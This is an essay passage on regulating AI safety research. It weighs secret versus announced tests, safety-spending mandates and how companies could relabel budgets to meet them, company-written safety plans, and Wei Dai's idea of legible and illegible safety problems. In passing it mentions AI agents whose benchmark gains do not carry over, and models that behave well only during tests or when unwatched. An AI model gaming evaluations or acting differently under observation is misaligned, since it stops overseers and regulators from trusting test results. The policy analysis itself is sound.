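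Keeping a test's content secret can also work on a company that is indifferent to risk, if the penalty is high compared with the cost of preparing. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares high-stakes exams to the policing of speeding drivers. Lazear concludes that a school should announce exactly what the test requires when learning is very hard for pupils, because spreading a limited incentive across the whole syllabus would make it too weak to change what pupils do.

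For example, suppose a regulator can examine ten of 100 possible dangers, and fines a company $1 million for each examined danger the company is unprepared for. Preparing for a danger costs one company $50,000 and another $200,000. If the regulator chooses at random, each danger a company is unprepared for costs it $100,000 in fines on average.

| Regulator's policy | Dangers the low-cost company prepares for | Dangers the high-cost company prepares for |
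|---|---|---|
| Announces all ten | 10 | 10 |
| Chooses all ten at random | 100 | 0 |
| Announces five and chooses five from the other 95 | 100 | 5 |

The mixed policy does best here, and it might also suit AI evaluations. Every company would have to pass a published core of tests, and the regulator would keep other tests secret. The secret tests would expose gains on one benchmark that do not carry over to others, like those Chen and colleagues' AI agents made.

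Neither kind of secrecy gives a company a reason to do work that no test covers. A company prepares for a hidden test because the regulator might choose it, but there is no test of conceptual research for the regulator to choose. Secrecy may also make the displacement worse. If preparing for ten announced tests takes the invented company 50 testers and preparing for 100 possible ones takes 80, the company has a reason to move 20 of its theorists to testing.

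Hidden tests could help theory. A company that cannot rehearse each test may find it cheaper to understand why its model misbehaves, which would help with many tests at once. But this would favour theorists whose ideas improve test results, and would not help those who argue that the tests cannot show a model to be safe.

### Requiring companies to spend

Since theory is hard to measure, a regulator might check only that a company pays for it. *Teacher incentives* (2003), an earlier article by Lazear, supports paying for inputs, such as time, when a job is risky and its output is hard to observe. Conceptual research fits that description. But *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2000) argues that firms monitor inputs when they know what workers should be doing. When they know less, they let workers decide what to do and pay for output. Neither kind of payment fits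 theorists well, because their output is hard to observe and it is unclear how they should spend their time.

In October 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The laws since adopted in the EU, California and New York set no such minimum. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety during one week, which suggests that the proposal might require a large change, although the estimate covers computing power rather than spending.

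Suppose a company spends $900 million a year on AI research, including $90 million on safety. A one-third rule would require it to spend $300 million on safety. It could comply without changing anybody's work by relabelling $210 million of existing projects as safety. Research on human feedback improves products but often counts as safety work, so the company could defend that label. Work on reliability or security could qualify too. It could also relabel $630 million of its other research as "product engineering". Its reported research budget would then fall to $270 million, and the original $90 million would be a third of that.

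Budde's general formula shows how much the ease of relabelling matters. Suppose again that testing is worth 1 and theory 2, that relabelled product work is worth nothing, and that a regulator rewards every unit of work a company labels as safety. If relabelling costs the company as much as doing real work, the best reward achieves 60% of the possible gain. If relabelling costs a tenth as much, the best reward achieves only 15%. Auditors could make relabelling harder, but they would have to decide whether each project was really about safety, and even specialists who count safety papers disagree about that.

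A company that obeyed the rule honestly might still do little more theory. If the invented company increased its safety staff in proportion to the extra spending and kept its 60-to-40 split, it would have 133 theorists instead of 40. That would be a big improvement, and unlike a testing requirement, the rule would not force the company to choose between the two groups. But the rule doesn't require the company to keep that split, so it could spend all the new money on work that also satisfies officials and customers.

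A narrower rule could require the company to employ at least 40 theorists. Officials could check names, contracts and timesheets, but not whether the theorists were any good, and the company might assign its best people to other work. A levy paid into an outside research fund would be harder to evade, because the money would leave the company. The fund would then have to judge the theorists, as philanthropic funders already do.

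### Asking for a company's own plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three points at which a regulator can intervene. The regulator can specify the technology a company uses, set a standard for the results, or require the company to make a plan. Coglianese and Lazer call the last approach management-based regulation. They consider it most suitable when companies differ a lot and their results are hard to monitor, and both conditions hold for AI safety.

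Food safety shows how the approach works. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which could not detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to analyse their own hazards. A processor has to identify every point in the plant where it could control a hazard, set a limit for each, and decide how to monitor the limits and how to respond when a limit is exceeded. It also has to keep records. The department does not approve the plan beforehand, but inspectors can read it and take their own samples.

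Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend the same approach for AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which work only if the regulator knows where the road goes. They argue that AI systems have too many uses and change too quickly for that, and prefer a "leash" that would let a company explore but require it to keep watching its systems. They point to the EU AI Act, which requires continuous risk management for high-risk uses. California's safety frameworks also resemble this approach, because each company writes its own.

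The approach has had some success. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to make safety plans. But in those cases researchers could measure the pollution and count the illnesses. If a company's plan for a highly capable AI rests on a mistaken idea about what the model is pursuing, researchers may have nothing to measure until the model does serious harm.

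Planning rules can also fail. After a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators developed a rule requiring companies to analyse what could go wrong with dangerous chemicals. The rule took effect in the 1990s and covered the petroleum industry, but it did not prevent the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where staff had treated safety paperwork as a formality.

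A planning rule could help conceptual research mainly by requiring a company to look for dangers that the regulator has not named. An outside reviewer may then notice a gap in the company's plan. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. A reviewer who understands alignment well might similarly ask how a company would know if its model behaved well only during tests.

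A regulator could go further and require every plan to list the dangers that the company's tests cannot detect. Officials could check that the list existed, and experts could use it to question the company. Writing an honest list would take some conceptual work, which would give the company a reason to consult its theorists. But the company would also have a reason to keep the list short, since a victim's lawyer might later use any entry as evidence that it knew of the danger.

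### Problems that leaders can see

Such a list would do some of what Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, considers most urgent. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, before it is solved. An illegible problem is so obscure or unfamiliar that they may go ahead without a solution, and researchers and funders are likely to overlook it too.

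Wei Dai argues that work on highly legible problems may do little good, or even harm. Suppose a company will release a powerful system once it has solved every problem its leaders can see, which will take four years. A hidden problem will take six years to solve, so the world will be exposed to it for two years. If extra researchers cut the work on the visible problems to two years, the exposure will last four. If somebody instead convinces the leaders that the hidden problem is real, they will wait six years before release. By this reasoning, making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

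Wei Dai had the idea after hearing that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Wei Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field but felt uneasy at the news, and concluded that what mattered was whether they worked on problems that others could not see.

If the argument is right, a mandate could do harm even if no theorists were moved to other work. Required tests might help a company solve its visible problems sooner, and good results might reassure leaders who did not know what the tests had missed. A mandate could also have the opposite effect if its tests revealed a danger that nobody had taken seriously.

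Many readers doubted the assumption that leaders wait for solutions. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic problems. Wei Dai replied that the argument still applies to any problems that do hold up a release.

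This reply saves the argument but narrows it. If leaders ignore visible problems, solving one doesn't bring the release forward, so the work does no harm of this kind, but making a hidden problem visible doesn't delay the release either. Explaining hidden problems to leaders is therefore most valuable where something forces them to act on what they learn, such as a law that forbids a release while a serious known danger remains.

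Another reader gave an example of useful work on a visible problem. Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was mediocre, so someone who improved that document could make the model safer without hastening its release.

Another objection, which Wei Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, is that work on visible problems may be a necessary step towards solving hidden ones. Aligning today's models is a fairly visible problem, but it may teach researchers what they need to know to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The history of debate gives the objection some support, because researchers could test debate properly only on better models. Wei Dai questions how promising such methods are and asks whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. The objection also doesn't defend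 all visible work equally well. An experiment on how models behave when they think nobody is watching could teach theorists something they need, while another round of a familiar hacking test probably would not.
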